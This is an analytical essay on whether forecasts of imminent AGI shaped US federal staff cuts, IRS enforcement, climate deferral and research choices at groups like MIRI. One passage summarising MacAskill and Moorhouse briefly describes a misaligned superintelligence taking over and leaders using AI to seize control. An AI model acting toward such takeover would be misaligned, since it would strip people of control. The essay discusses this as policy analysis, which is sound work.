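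The government has restored very little. OPM's *Workforce Changes* puts the net loss from 20 January 2025 through September 2026 at 258,108 employees, though some defence data are missing. In *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year* (2026), the data analyst Abigail Haddad found that people were leaving at about the usual rate again and that hiring had picked up since May. But permanent hiring was still about a quarter below normal, and the permanent workforce had shrunk by roughly another 20,000 between January and August. These figures have since become harder to follow. On 1 December, Heckman reported in *OPM pulls federal workforce data from website* (2026) that OPM had disabled two public dashboards while it reviewed how accessible the underlying data were.

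### Who expected AGI

The best-known evidence is a remark made to either Farrell or Shalizi that losing experts did not matter because AGI would come in 2026. The speaker added that the government would have to eliminate most of these positions by then anyway. On that view, firing the experts in 2025 only brought an unavoidable loss forward by a year.

The remark is very weak evidence. The essay paraphrases it and identifies the speaker only as "DOGE-adjacent". The conversation took place shortly after the November 2024 election, before DOGE had begun work. The remark matters a great deal if the speaker went on to help choose which staff to cut, but if the speaker merely knew people who did, it shows that the idea was circulating among them. The speaker was also answering an objection, and people often defend a plan with arguments that had nothing to do with why they adopted it.

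The evidence about Musk, who led DOGE, is better. In April 2024 he predicted that AI would be smarter than any human around the end of 2025, according to a news report cited by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. He stated this very short timeline publicly before DOGE existed, so his case passes the first two tests for whether a belief caused a decision. But Musk did not sign the executive orders, and agency heads had a say in which of their employees could take the resignation offer. A person's belief in AGI also does not explain everything they do.

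Officials were more open about automation. In early February 2025, Thomas Shedd told staff that the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, was pursuing an "AI-first strategy". Shedd, a former Tesla engineer, had just taken over the agency's technology arm. WIRED reported in *Elon Musk Ally Tells Staff ‘AI-First’ Is the Future* that he wanted the agency to operate like a software startup, bring together data from across the government, and offer every agency AI agents that write code. He thought much government work could be automated, especially financial tasks. 404 Media obtained a recording of the meeting and confirmed the plan for coding agents in *Things Are Going to Get Intense*.

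An unnamed US official who was watching DOGE closely told the Washington Post that "the end goal is replacing the human workforce with machines". Raw Story's *'Replacing human workforce'* and Schneier and Sanders's *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025) both quote this remark, but it is one observer's view of DOGE's aims. Schneier and Sanders add that spokespeople for DOGE and the White House did not respond to requests for comment.

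Shedd's statement is much stronger evidence than the AGI remark because he was a named official recorded describing his agency's plans. But it is evidence for a different belief, because an agent that writes code or processes invoices need not be close to AGI. Shedd could have wanted all these projects even if he expected AGI in 2060. The resignation offer had also gone out before he spoke. He may have discussed his plans with DOGE earlier, but the meeting alone cannot show that those plans led to the offer.

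### The stated reasons and the pattern of the cuts

AGI does not appear in the main official justifications. The February 2025 executive order that told agencies to prepare for large layoffs cited "waste, bloat, and insularity". In its August 2026 defence of deferred resignation, OPM similarly argued that the government should not spend money on work that the law doesn't require and the public doesn't value, and that it should concentrate on the administration's priorities. OPM mentioned neither AGI nor AI, although by then the claim that machines could do the work would have been an obvious argument to make. Under the third test, this counts against AGI as a cause. Officials may have kept quiet to avoid ridicule, but Shedd and Musk both spoke openly about AI.

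The fourth test is to ask what would have happened without the belief. If an AI forecast had guided the cuts, they should have been deepest in work that AI could plausibly take over. Some of the figures fit this pattern. GSA and OPM employ mostly office workers, and each lost more than a third of its staff. But the Social Security Administration, which processes disability claims and pensions on a very large scale, lost only slightly more than the average. The government also cut nearly all of USAID's staff, whose work in poor countries is hard to automate.

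Hiring in 2026 was no more selective. Haddad found that the Department of Veterans Affairs hired six claims examiners between January and August, compared with about 1,000 normally. Claims examiners decide disability claims from files, so someone who expected AGI might well stop recruiting them. Over the same months, the government hired one food inspector instead of the usual 290 or so, and no language model can examine food in a processing plant by itself. Hiring almost stopped in both occupations, which suggests that something other than AI's abilities caused the drop.

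The exemptions also tell against an AI forecast. Deferred resignation excluded positions in national security, immigration enforcement and public safety across the government, and agency heads could exempt others. Those exclusions match the president's priorities much better than they match the limits of AI. They also fit poorly with the AGI remark, which dismissed the worry that firing large numbers of experts would harm national security. If people who shared that view had written the rules, they would have had little reason to protect national security posts. (The protection was incomplete, since the Defense Department offered its own programme and lost more than a tenth of its civilian staff.)

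This comparison partly reflects who wanted to leave, because most of those who left resigned or retired. An agency could have hoped to lose clerks but lost engineers instead. The lists of positions that each agency head exempted would be better evidence, because they show which jobs officials thought they needed to keep.

### Savings, control and Russell Vought

Saving money was the most obvious alternative motive. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, estimates in *$11 Billion Resignation Program* that the government paid at least $11 billion to employees who had stopped working under the deferred resignation programme. That is about $79,000 for each of the nearly 140,000 people. Because the government stops paying a salary once somebody leaves, the programme could pay for itself fairly quickly if most of the posts stay empty. The expense is therefore compatible with a wish to save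 money, at least in agencies that do not bring in revenue.

A desire for more presidential control explains some features of the cuts that a desire to save money does not. The Washington Post, as quoted by Raw Story, describes the aim as a smaller government that does less to oversee private business and is far more responsive to the president. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration’s Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency*, the president's 2026 budget proposed reducing the workforce by about 140,000, or 6%. By November 2025 the administration had already cut nearly 10%, mostly before Congress finished the spending bills that pay for federal staff. An administration that wanted only to save money could have asked Congress for smaller budgets, though it might also have acted first because that was faster.

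Tech Policy Press' *Anatomy of an AI Coup* calls Russell Vought an architect of Project 2025, a conservative plan for a second Trump term. Vought runs the White House Office of Management and Budget. In his chapter of the project's 2023 handbook, he wrote that a conservative president would need the boldness to "bend or break the bureaucracy to the presidential will". In a speech the same year, which ProPublica later published, he said he wanted officials to be "traumatically affected" and regulators to lack the money to write rules. Vought thinks much of the officials' work should not be done at all, so these aims don't depend on AI doing it.

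The plans for control are also older than the recent excitement about AGI. In October 2020, two years before ChatGPT, Trump signed an order that would have made it easier to dismiss many career officials. Vought was already his budget director. President Biden revoked the order, and Trump reinstated the policy on his first day back in office. Evidence of this kind counts most against the AGI explanation, because the recent excitement could not have prompted plans made before it began.

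Large cuts would therefore very probably have happened even if nobody in Washington had heard of AGI. But a few people who expected it soon could have made the cuts deeper or more careless. Firing experts is normally risky, and someone who expects machines to replace those experts within a year or two has less reason to worry about that risk. The remark about 2026 fits this pattern, since it dismisses a drawback of the cuts without explaining why anyone wanted them. However, no public evidence identifies any post that the government would have kept if the people around DOGE had expected AGI in 2040.

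### Excuse or belief

The AI Now Institute argues that AGI serves in politics as "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over everything else. People who promised technical fixes in the past had to say how the technology would solve the problem, it argues, but with AGI they need only assert that everything is about to change. AI Now sees similar reasoning in debates about DOGE transforming government, and warns that it could make federal funding for science seem unnecessary. It also thinks the supposed race to AGI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing AI systems affect people's lives.

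The word "excuse" in that passage refers to inaction, so applying it to DOGE requires a further inference. AI Now's evidence about DOGE is a podcast interview with Ben Buchanan in which the journalist Ezra Klein described a general feeling that government would have to be taken apart and rebuilt for the age of AGI. The interview shows that educated people in Washington were discussing the idea, but not that DOGE used it to justify a particular cut.

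If officials had been using AGI as an excuse to cut a civil service they disliked, they would have talked about AGI in orders, hearings and press releases, but they mostly talked about waste. The clearest statement about AGI comes from a private conversation. If that speaker was being honest, the pattern looks more like a belief that some people held but rarely stated in public. AI Now's argument may describe the wider debate well, but it doesn't fit well with what the government said about these cuts.

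Internal messages from before 28 January 2025 would be strong evidence of belief in imminent AGI if they discussed when it would arrive and used that date to decide how many people to keep. If the date first appeared in talking points written after the staffing numbers were fixed, it would look like an excuse. A sincere believer should also change the plan when the forecast changes. If someone hears that AGI is five years further away and still wants the same cuts by the same date, their case for the cuts did not depend on the forecast.

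Another clue to what officials expected is how they prepared. Anyone who expected AI to take over government jobs would want to know which system would do which job, and would try to keep the people needed to install it. The administration did pursue AI tools, especially at GSA. But Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* argues that DOGE made adoption harder in agencies where it was already difficult by presenting AI as a way to reduce staff. Rehiring also suggests a lack of preparation. In August 2026, Newhouse covered the dispute over replacements for Government Executive in *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (2026). The outlet also reported that month that GSA, the agency with the AI-first strategy, was looking to "meaningfully increase" hiring after losing more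 than a third of its staff.

None of this proves the belief was insincere. People often act carelessly on sincere beliefs, and DOGE worked in a great hurry. An official who expected AGI within a year might have thought a detailed transition plan was a waste of effort.

### The tax agency's AI claim

In May 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended staff cuts at the IRS by telling a House hearing that better information technology and the "AI boom" would help the agency keep up its collections with fewer people. Around the same time, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS, found that the agency had lost about 31% of its revenue agents, the employees who audit complicated returns.

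Bessent's claim was about AI in the near future, not AGI. A program can pick suspicious returns or send a taxpayer a well-timed letter without matching people at most mental work. The claim also had a short deadline and a result that anyone could measure in dollars. Neither its success nor its failure would show how close AGI was.

Nor can the statement explain the departures that came before it. The resignation offer was nearly government-wide, and many of the revenue agents had already gone or agreed to go when Bessent spoke. Republicans in Congress had also spent years blocking money for the IRS, as Reuters notes in *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. The belief in technology may matter more for what happened next. For the 2027 fiscal year, the administration requested $4.1 billion for enforcement, a cut of 18%, and Bessent defended the smaller budget by pointing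 to technology. (The US fiscal year ends on 30 September.)

The desire to save money does not easily explain the proposed IRS cut. Leddy's *Bessent Defends Proposed $1.4B IRS Budget Cut* reports that Senator Jack Reed, at a Senate hearing, cited the agency's own estimate that each dollar spent on enforcement brings in $11. At that rate, the proposed cut of about $0.9 billion would lose roughly $10 billion in revenue, although the last dollar of a budget may well earn less than the average one. A government that wants to reduce its deficit should cut tax auditors only if it expects something else to bring in the money. Bessent's faith in technology would explain that expectation, though the cut would also make sense without it if the government simply wanted fewer audits.

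### Recoveries up, audits down

In April 2026, Bessent told senators that enforcement recoveries had risen 12% to nearly $41 billion despite the cuts. He credited technology that prompts taxpayers to fix likely errors before an audit begins. He called the previous administration's hiring of enforcement officers a "scoring gimmick", meaning it looked good in budget projections, and said new officers lacked the expertise to be effective.

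The $41 billion cannot be a full year's total, since IRS enforcement brought in $93.8 billion in fiscal 2025. Treasury officials told Reuters that the 12% increase covered the first five months of fiscal 2026. If that increase held all year, the total would reach about $105 billion, above the 2024 record of $98.7 billion. That would be an achievement for a smaller agency, and critics who expected collections to collapse immediately would have been wrong.

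Most of this money comes from unpaid balances, which the IRS can pursue with letters and phone calls, rather than from audits. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says* summarises the inspector general's August 2026 report, which found that collection revenue rose 17% between fiscal 2023 and 2025. It rose mainly because the IRS had resumed automated notices that it had paused at times during the pandemic. This supports Bessent's general point that computers can bring in money without many officers, although resuming the notices did not require an AI boom.

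A few big cases may also account for part of the 2026 increase. The total rose 12% to $41 billion, about $4.4 billion more than in the same five months a year earlier. The head of the IRS, Frank Bisignano, said the agency had collected about $2 billion from its top five cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS CEO Promises Audits of Wealthy as Democrats Slam Worker Cuts* (2026). The previous year had large cases too, so not all of the $2 billion adds to the increase.

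The IRS staff who do audits and collections grew from 20,098 to 27,217 during fiscal 2024, with money from the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, but fell to 17,517 by January 2026. In fiscal 2025, the IRS opened about 30% fewer audits of individuals than in the year before, and 27% fewer of people with incomes above $400,000. The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026) reports that new audits in the division for small businesses and the self-employed were on hold from March 2025 until the end of September. Revenue from audits fell from about $10 billion to $6.5 billion, according to CBS News's *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*.

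The 35% drop looks especially large because 2024 was an unusually good year. Audit revenue rose 41% that year, which implies about $7.1 billion in 2023. Revenue in 2025 was about 8% below that, and by the end of fiscal 2025 the number of audit and collection staff was also slightly below its 2023 level. Staffing and revenue therefore rose and fell together, and these totals show no sign that AI was already making the remaining auditors far more productive.

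Total tax receipts are little help in judging the claim. The IRS collected a record $5.6 trillion in fiscal 2026, according to Newsroom America's *IRS Reports Record $5.6 Trillion in Collections and Faster Refunds* (2026), but receipts rise with wages, profits and prices, and enforcement brought in less than 2% of the total in fiscal 2025. The revenue that auditors brought in fell by a third in 2025, even as total receipts reached a new high.

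### Why recoveries lag behind staffing

An IRS audit can take years to bring in money. An agent must examine the return, ask for records and propose additional tax. The taxpayer may then appeal or go to court, and may delay payment even after losing. Much of what the IRS collects from audits in 2026 therefore comes from work its staff began before the cuts.

A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose that 20% of the money from an average audit arrives in the year the audit opens, 30% in each of the next two years, and 20% in the fourth. If A(t) is the number of audits opened in year t and v is the average amount each one brings in, revenue in year t is

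R(t) = v × [0.2 A(t) + 0.3 A(t−1) + 0.3 A(t−2) + 0.2 A(t−3)].

If the agency opens 30% fewer audits from this year on, revenue falls by only 6% in the first year, 15% in the second, 24% in the third and 30% in the fourth. After one year, an official could truthfully report that the agency had lost almost a third of its new audits but hardly any revenue. If better reminder letters brought in enough extra money that year, the official could even report that revenue had risen.

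Actual audit revenue fell much faster than in this example. One likely reason is that departing agents left audits unfinished, so the IRS also lost some of the money from work already under way. The inspector general expects the effects of the staff cuts to "become more apparent over time". One early sign is that the additional tax auditors propose, which comes before any money is collected, fell from $31.9 billion in fiscal 2023 to $26.8 billion in fiscal 2025.

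The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, estimates that the cuts to IRS staff and funding will reduce revenue by $861 billion, according to News From The States' *Less people and better results*. That must be a total for many years, since all enforcement brings in less than $100 billion a year. Such estimates are uncertain because they depend on how much people will underpay when they think an audit is unlikely. Enforcement statistics don't include underpayment that nobody catches.

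An earlier round of IRS cuts supports the pessimists. Enforcement staff fell by roughly 30% between 2010 and 2021, and audit rates dropped by 77% for millionaires and by about half for large corporations, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Letter to Acting Commissioner Bessent on Audit Fairness*. The IRS did not have today's AI then, so the results could be better this time. Administration officials say AI will choose audit targets more accurately and allow smaller teams to investigate them, but they have not released comprehensive plans, according to The Accountant. Without such plans, outsiders cannot tell which of the missing auditors' tasks AI is meant to do.

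Taxpayers have already noticed a difference in service. The IRS says about 90% of people who filed electronically in 2026 got their refunds in less than 21 days, and more of them used its online accounts. Software has handled most returns for years with little human attention. People who needed to talk to somebody did worse. The IRS lost 4,566 customer service representatives through deferred resignation, later got permission to replace many of them, and then missed its hiring goals. According to the Partnership's analysis, average hold times rose 75% from the previous filing season, and representatives answered only 31% of calls on the busiest line. The Tax Policy Center (2026) also testified in April that taxpayers had probably received less help with their returns because of the cuts.

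The audits that the IRS did not open in 2025 would have brought in money over the following years, so the hardest test of Bessent's claim will come around 2027 and 2028. If AI does not fill the gap by then, the agency will not be able to recover quickly. Bessent pointed out that new enforcement officers are not very effective, which is also a reason to be careful about losing experienced ones. Haddad found that the IRS hired one revenue agent between January and August 2026. It usually hires about 370 in those months.

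## Leaving hard problems to future AI

Bessent expected technology to make up for missing tax auditors within a year or two. Some people extend this reasoning to much harder problems, such as curing dementia or stopping climate change. If AI will soon solve these faster and more cheaply than people can, much of governments' current work on them may be wasted. The best argument for waiting comes from a calculation about when to buy a computer.

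### When waiting finishes a job sooner

*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a December 1999 paper by Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, examines when a scientist should start a very long calculation. The computing power available at a given price was doubling every 18 months, a trend the paper attributes to Moore's law. A scientist who bought a computer immediately would be limited to its speed until the job ended, while one who waited would start later on a faster machine. The paper is light-hearted (one strategy involves two years at the beach), but the mathematics is sound.

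Suppose the job would take T years on today's machines and speed doubles every d years. After a wait of s years, a new machine is 2^(s/d) times as fast, so the total time is

s + T × 2^(−s/d).

The first term is the wait and the second is the computing time. At the very start, waiting saves computing time at a rate of T × ln 2 / d years for each year of delay. It pays only if that rate is above 1, which means that T must exceed d/ln 2. With d at 1.5 years, the threshold is about 2.2 years, or 26 months, and anyone with a shorter job should start immediately. For a longer job, the best wait is

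s* = (d / ln 2) × ln(T × ln 2 / d).

For a ten-year job, the best wait is about 3.3 years. A computer bought then is 4.6 times as fast and needs about 2.2 years, so the job finishes after about 5.5 years. The exact date matters little, since the job would still finish after about six years if the buyer waited two years or five. A buyer who waited 9.9 years would finish at the same time as a colleague who had started on the first day.

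Waiting helps most with the largest calculations. One that would take a century on today's machines would be finished in about ten and a half years, including a wait of 8.3 years before starting.

AI seems to strengthen the argument for waiting. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper for Forethought, estimate that better software and more hardware could multiply the "AI population" by about 25 each year. If the speed of solving a problem rose that fast, the job length above which waiting saves time would fall from 26 months to less than four. A ten-year job would take about 17 months, including 13 months of waiting. That assumption is very generous, because 25 times as many AI researchers cannot make a clinical trial or a treaty negotiation go 25 times faster. But even if speed only doubled every year, waiting would still save time on any job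 longer than about a year and a half.

The risk of waiting also looks limited. If computers stopped improving on the day the wait began, the buyer with the ten-year job would finish after 13.3 years, 3.3 years later than by starting at once. If they improved as expected, the buyer would finish 4.5 years sooner, so waiting is a good bet at even odds.

### Where the formula fails

The calculation depends on progress continuing whether or not anyone does the work. A few scientists could go to the beach and wait for faster computers because other customers kept buying, and those sales paid for the next generation of chips. If every customer had waited, the chips would have improved more slowly. Public bodies can be in a similar position to those customers, because their work produces what a future AI would need. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people can get AI's help sooner by gathering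 good data and working out well-defined questions. If a river authority closes its flood gauges while it waits for better forecasting software, there will be less data to train that software on.

The formula also leaves out the value of partial results, since it counts only the finishing date. That is reasonable for a simulation whose answer comes at the end, but not for a vaccination campaign, which has already protected half the children when it is half done.

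Partial results can also make the finish come sooner. Suppose the scientist starts now, keeps moving to the newest machine and carries the unfinished calculation across each time. After t years, the work done, measured in years of computing on today's machine, is

(d / ln 2) × (2^(t/d) − 1).

This reaches ten after about 3.7 years, compared with 5.5 years for the best wait. It costs more because the scientist has to pay for computing throughout. But an institution that keeps its staff and gives them better tools every year is much closer to this case than to a single purchase. Even a machine that soon becomes obsolete can be worth building. *Computational Asteroseismology* describes a specialised parallel computer for research on stars. Processor speeds quadrupled soon after its builders finished it, but by then it had made a new method of analysis feasible.

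Finally, the formula requires a known rate of progress. Moore's law had held since the 1960s, a much longer record than any trend in today's AI. Yet according to the Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore's Law* (2020), easy improvements in computing began to end at the turn of the millennium, just as Gottbrath and colleagues were writing. *Simulations* (2012), which restates the waiting rule, also warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point.

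Overestimating the rate of progress can turn a short delay into an endless one. Suppose computers stop improving, but after waiting 3.3 years the scientist still believes that their speed doubles every 18 months. The job would still take ten years on the available computers, so the scientist would again calculate that it is best to wait 3.3 years, and would get the same result every time. A government can make the same mistake if it defers a problem because its advisers expect AGI in three years, then defers it again three years later because they still expect AGI in three years.

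### What can wait for superintelligence

MacAskill and Moorhouse examine the most ambitious version of the argument, which holds that the only problem worth working on now is alignment, or making sure an AI has the aims people want it to have. On this view, work on anything else would be pointless because a badly misaligned superintelligence would take over and make the other problems irrelevant, while people could use an aligned one to solve them.

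They accept this conclusion for some kinds of work. If AI is about to make the search for new drugs much faster, searching by hand today helps only until that AI arrives. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technologies that reshape people's preferences, though they would like a few people to develop expertise in them.

Their drug example applies to only part of drug development. They expect AI to speed up research least where experiments are slow or expensive, and they include drug development among those fields. A health ministry that followed their advice could stop screening compounds by hand, but it would still need clinics, trial staff and regulators once AI produced many promising ones.

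They make an exception for problems that arise before AI can manage them. A political leader or the head of an AI company might use moderately capable AI to take complete control of a country. Nobody could then count on a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because whoever had seized power would control it. AI might also damage public debate before it could help repair it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse make another exception for opportunities that close early, even when the problem comes late. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not shorten the process much. Rules that governments set now may also last. They note that the last significant agreement on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years with little change, and they expect major new ones by around 2027.

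Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power to a 20% chance of having all of it. If so, both would gain by promising to share power before either had built superintelligence. The winner would have no reason to make that promise afterward.

These exceptions cover a lot of ordinary government work, since most public agencies deal with harm that is happening now. But MacAskill and Moorhouse offer categories, not a way to weigh the harm of waiting against the savings. Waiting can be the better choice even when a problem does some damage today, if solving it later is much cheaper. Deciding whether to wait requires estimates of both, and climate policy has better estimates than most fields.

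### Schmidt's bet

At an AI summit in Washington in October 2024, the presenters asked Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, whether the country could meet AI's energy needs without disregarding conservation goals. According to Business Insider's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt says we should go all in* (2024), he replied that the climate goals were out of reach anyway because "we're not organized to do it". He said he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem" than constrain AI and still have the problem. A month earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had listed "fixing the climate" among the triumphs he expected from AI (Elsayed-Ali, 2025).

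Schmidt was arguing against limits on AI, not proposing that governments put off all climate work. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025), he asked Congress to invest heavily in transmission lines and energy storage and to make fusion a national priority. He expects AI to make grids more efficient and speed up the development of new energy sources. Others could still use his remark to justify deferral, especially his claim that the goals will be missed anyway.

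The AI critic Gary Marcus replied in *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change* that Schmidt has a large stake in companies that build AI, and that a few billionaires should not make such a bet for everyone. Marcus also called AI's benefits speculative and doubted that the models of the time could reason reliably. His doubt about reasoning carries much less weight now because models have improved so much.

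Marcus also quoted the machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, who said that large language models are "not the AI we need to address climate change". Joshi (2026) found some support for this in *The AI Climate Hoax*, a report published by climate campaigners, which reviewed prominent claims about AI's climate benefits. Most of the claims concerned older, narrower systems that use far less energy than chatbots. Only 26% cited published academic research, and 36% cited no evidence. Joshi found no case of consumer chatbots producing a substantial and verifiable cut in emissions.

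This is good evidence that companies have oversold what AI has done for the climate so far. It is weaker evidence against Schmidt's bet, which is about what AI will do later. The distinction between chatbots and scientific tools may also fade as general-purpose models do more research. Some still defend the bet, as an investor does in Heatmap News' *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026).

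If countries miss their climate goals because they are badly organised, as Schmidt expects, a new invention may not help much. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence Won't Solve Climate Change* argues that the technology to replace fossil fuels already exists. Schmidt could answer that cheap enough clean power needs less organisation, because people will buy it to save money. The falling price of solar panels partly supports him, but somebody still has to approve the power lines and close the coal plants.

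### What a ten-year wait emits

The waiting formula leaves out everything that happens before the job is finished. That omission is decisive for climate change because much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the atmosphere for centuries. Warming is roughly proportional to the total amount ever emitted, at about 0.45°C per trillion tonnes. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes a year, so ten more years at that rate would add about 0.18°C.

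If emissions stay at E tonnes a year for s years and then fall in a straight line to zero over L years, the total is

E × (s + L/2).

Suppose the world could reach zero emissions in 30 years by starting now, emitting another 600 billion tonnes on the way. If it instead waited ten years for AI that made the whole transition possible in 15, it would reach zero five years sooner but emit 700 billion tonnes, causing more warming. After a ten-year wait, AI would have to cut the transition to less than ten years to keep total emissions below those from starting now. After a 15-year wait, even an overnight transition would only match them.

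Even this comparison overstates the case for waiting, because a world that starts cutting emissions now can also use the AI when it arrives. The table assumes that AI arriving in year 10 would let the world eliminate its remaining emissions within five years, and that without AI the transition takes 30 years from whenever it starts.

| Plan | Emissions and added warming if AI arrives in year 10 | Emissions and added warming if it does not |
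|---|---|---|
| Start cutting now | 400 billion tonnes, 0.18°C | 600 billion tonnes, 0.27°C |
| Wait ten years | 500 billion tonnes, 0.23°C | 1,000 billion tonnes, 0.45°C |

Cutting emissions now leads to less warming than waiting, whether or not AI arrives, so the case for waiting has to be about money. Early cuts may cost more than later ones, and governments could spend the savings on sea walls or on removing carbon from the air. But removing an extra 400 billion tonnes would cost $40 trillion even at $100 a tonne, which is far below the current price of capturing it from the air by machine. AI might make removal much cheaper, but it could not bring back people who had died in heatwaves, and a melted ice sheet might take thousands of years to regrow.

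Waiting can also leave more work for later. Joshi describes companies building new gas plants to supply data centres, and utilities keeping coal plants open longer than planned. Many of these plants could run for decades, so even if better AI arrived, there would be more plants to replace.

A world that misses the goal of 1.5°C is still much better off stopping at 2°C than at 3°C. A recent UN Environment Programme report found that the world had nearly lost the chance to stay below 1.5°C, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review. The UN report still called for rapid cuts, along with carbon removal. Schmidt might object that governments have shown they won't start now, and that waiting for AI does no extra harm if emissions would have stayed high anyway. But even cuts too small to meet the goal would limit warming.

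Most emissions cuts don't require governments to constrain AI either. Joshi cites International Energy Agency figures showing that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, although the agency expects their consumption to double by 2030. Data centres compete with electric cars and heating for grid capacity, but a government can support all three. Coal and gas currently supply more than half of data centres' electricity, and a government can ask AI companies to run on clean power. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on them to do so by 2030, as St. John (2026) reported in *AI companies should release environmental impact, commit to clean energy*.

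A company's carbon accounts can omit emissions that its electricity use causes. MIT Sloan describes a deal in which a data centre took power from an existing plant whose output did not grow. Other customers then drew more from a grid where coal and gas supply nearly 60% of the power, so emissions rose without appearing in the firm's carbon account. Sterman and Turliuk (2026), in *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, weigh AI's emissions against the reductions it may enable, allowing for delays and faster economic growth. They favour a carbon price, which would also encourage more AI research on climate solutions. A July 2026 proposal, covered in Climate Action's *Former UN Climate Chief and UK Net Zero Minister*, would have AI cut more emissions than it causes.

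### Officials who have given this reason

Two members of President Trump's cabinet, including Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, have said something close to what Schmidt said. At a House committee hearing in May 2025 on a budget that would slash environmental programmes and research grants, Burgum said the country would have "plenty of time" for any problem with temperatures if it dealt with Iran's nuclear programme and with AI, according to Columbia Law School's *Interior Secretary Downplays the Risks of Climate Change*. That September he went further, telling reporters that "what's going to save the planet is winning the AI arms race" and that rising temperatures were "all solvable" (Schonhardt and Hiar, 2025, *Burgum: Losing AI race is more dangerous than climate change*).

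In an interview with the BBC's Justin Rowlatt, *US energy chief tells BBC nuclear fusion will soon power the world*, Energy Secretary Chris Wright predicted that AI would help researchers work out how to harness fusion within five years, and that fusion would supply electricity grids in eight to 15. He therefore thinks people need not worry too much about emissions. He repeated the forecast in Bloomberg's *Fusion Power Possible in Eight Years, US Energy Chief Says* (2025). Most scientists think commercial fusion is still a long way off. Even if fusion arrived in 15 years and immediately ended all emissions, emissions at today's rate would add 600 billion tonnes before then.

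Both men stated the belief publicly while defending the administration's policies, but it poorly explains what the administration did. The administration stopped work on nearly complete offshore wind farms and cancelled a $4.9 billion loan guarantee for a grid upgrade. Someone who thought the AI race depended on getting more power quickly would have wanted both the wind farms and the upgrade. Jesse Jenkins, an energy researcher at Princeton, and Aaron Bartnick, a former Biden White House official, each made this argument to Schonhardt and Hiar. Burgum's department replied that winning the race required reliable and affordable power, but did not explain why it was cancelling clean energy projects.

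Wright also had other reasons. He told Rowlatt that wind power had received subsidies for 33 years and solar for 25, which he considered long enough. He expected the world to stop using fossil fuels in "generations", not in two or three decades. That timeline is hard to reconcile with a forecast that fusion would be rapidly reducing emissions within about 15 years.

The official justification for the most important recent change in US climate law was legal and did not rely on future AI. In February 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew its endangerment finding, the basis for limits on greenhouse gases from new vehicles. The agency argued that the Clean Air Act gave it no authority to set such limits in response to climate change, as Pillion (2026) reported in *Trump EPA Dropped Controversial DOE Report From Endangerment Finding Repeal*. It said the decision did not depend on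 climate science, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations*. Trump called concerns about both warming and AI a "hoax" that September, according to Gearino (2026) in *AI's Meet-Cute With Climate Denial*, so his stated view of climate change does not depend on AI solving it.

Holder's *'The last thing we should do'* reports that former prime minister Tony Blair called for Britain to abandon its net zero targets and prioritise AI. Takver's *AI vs. Net Zero* describes British politicians who use data centres' demand for electricity to attack the government's clean energy goals. They can make that argument without believing that AI will ever help the climate.

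Lancaster University's *Why relying on new technology won't save the planet* summarises research by Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson, who describe how a long cycle of promises about future technology has held back climate action. These promises already included fusion before officials added AI. But Lamb and Mattila (2025) caution in *Intent in climate delay discourses* that similar arguments can come from interest groups seeking delay or from citizens with legitimate concerns, so one cannot infer a speaker's motive from the argument alone.

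As with the federal staff cuts, officials' preparations are better evidence. An AI would need good data to help with climate change, yet the administration proposed deep cuts to funding for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The proposal raised fears for the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, which has the longest record of direct measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Wright dismissed such fears as rumours and denied that the cuts would damage climate research. If the observatory did close for five years, the missed measurements could not be taken later, though a future AI might be able to estimate them.

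## Research programmes dropped, cut or redirected

Burgum and Wright praised AI's promise while defending decisions that had other explanations. The link to AGI is clearer at two nonprofit organisations, which each gave a forecast of AGI as a reason for stopping some of their own work. The White House has tried to cut public scientific research while spending more on AI, which has led critics to suspect similar reasoning.

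### Two nonprofits that changed course

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, spent most of its history studying how to build AI far smarter than people without causing a catastrophe. One of its teams worked on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and to reason well about them. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It wanted governments to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better.

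The agent foundations team left MIRI in June 2024. MIRI explained in its newsletter that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had sponsored the team, had become pessimistic about such work producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes". In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month.

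MIRI meanwhile hired for its new work. According to MIRI (2025), by the end of 2025 it had about seven people in communications and a governance team that had drafted an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence. It still supported "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". Donors were willing to fund the change. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the fundraiser raised $3.4 million and that gifts of $10 million and $2.9 million followed.

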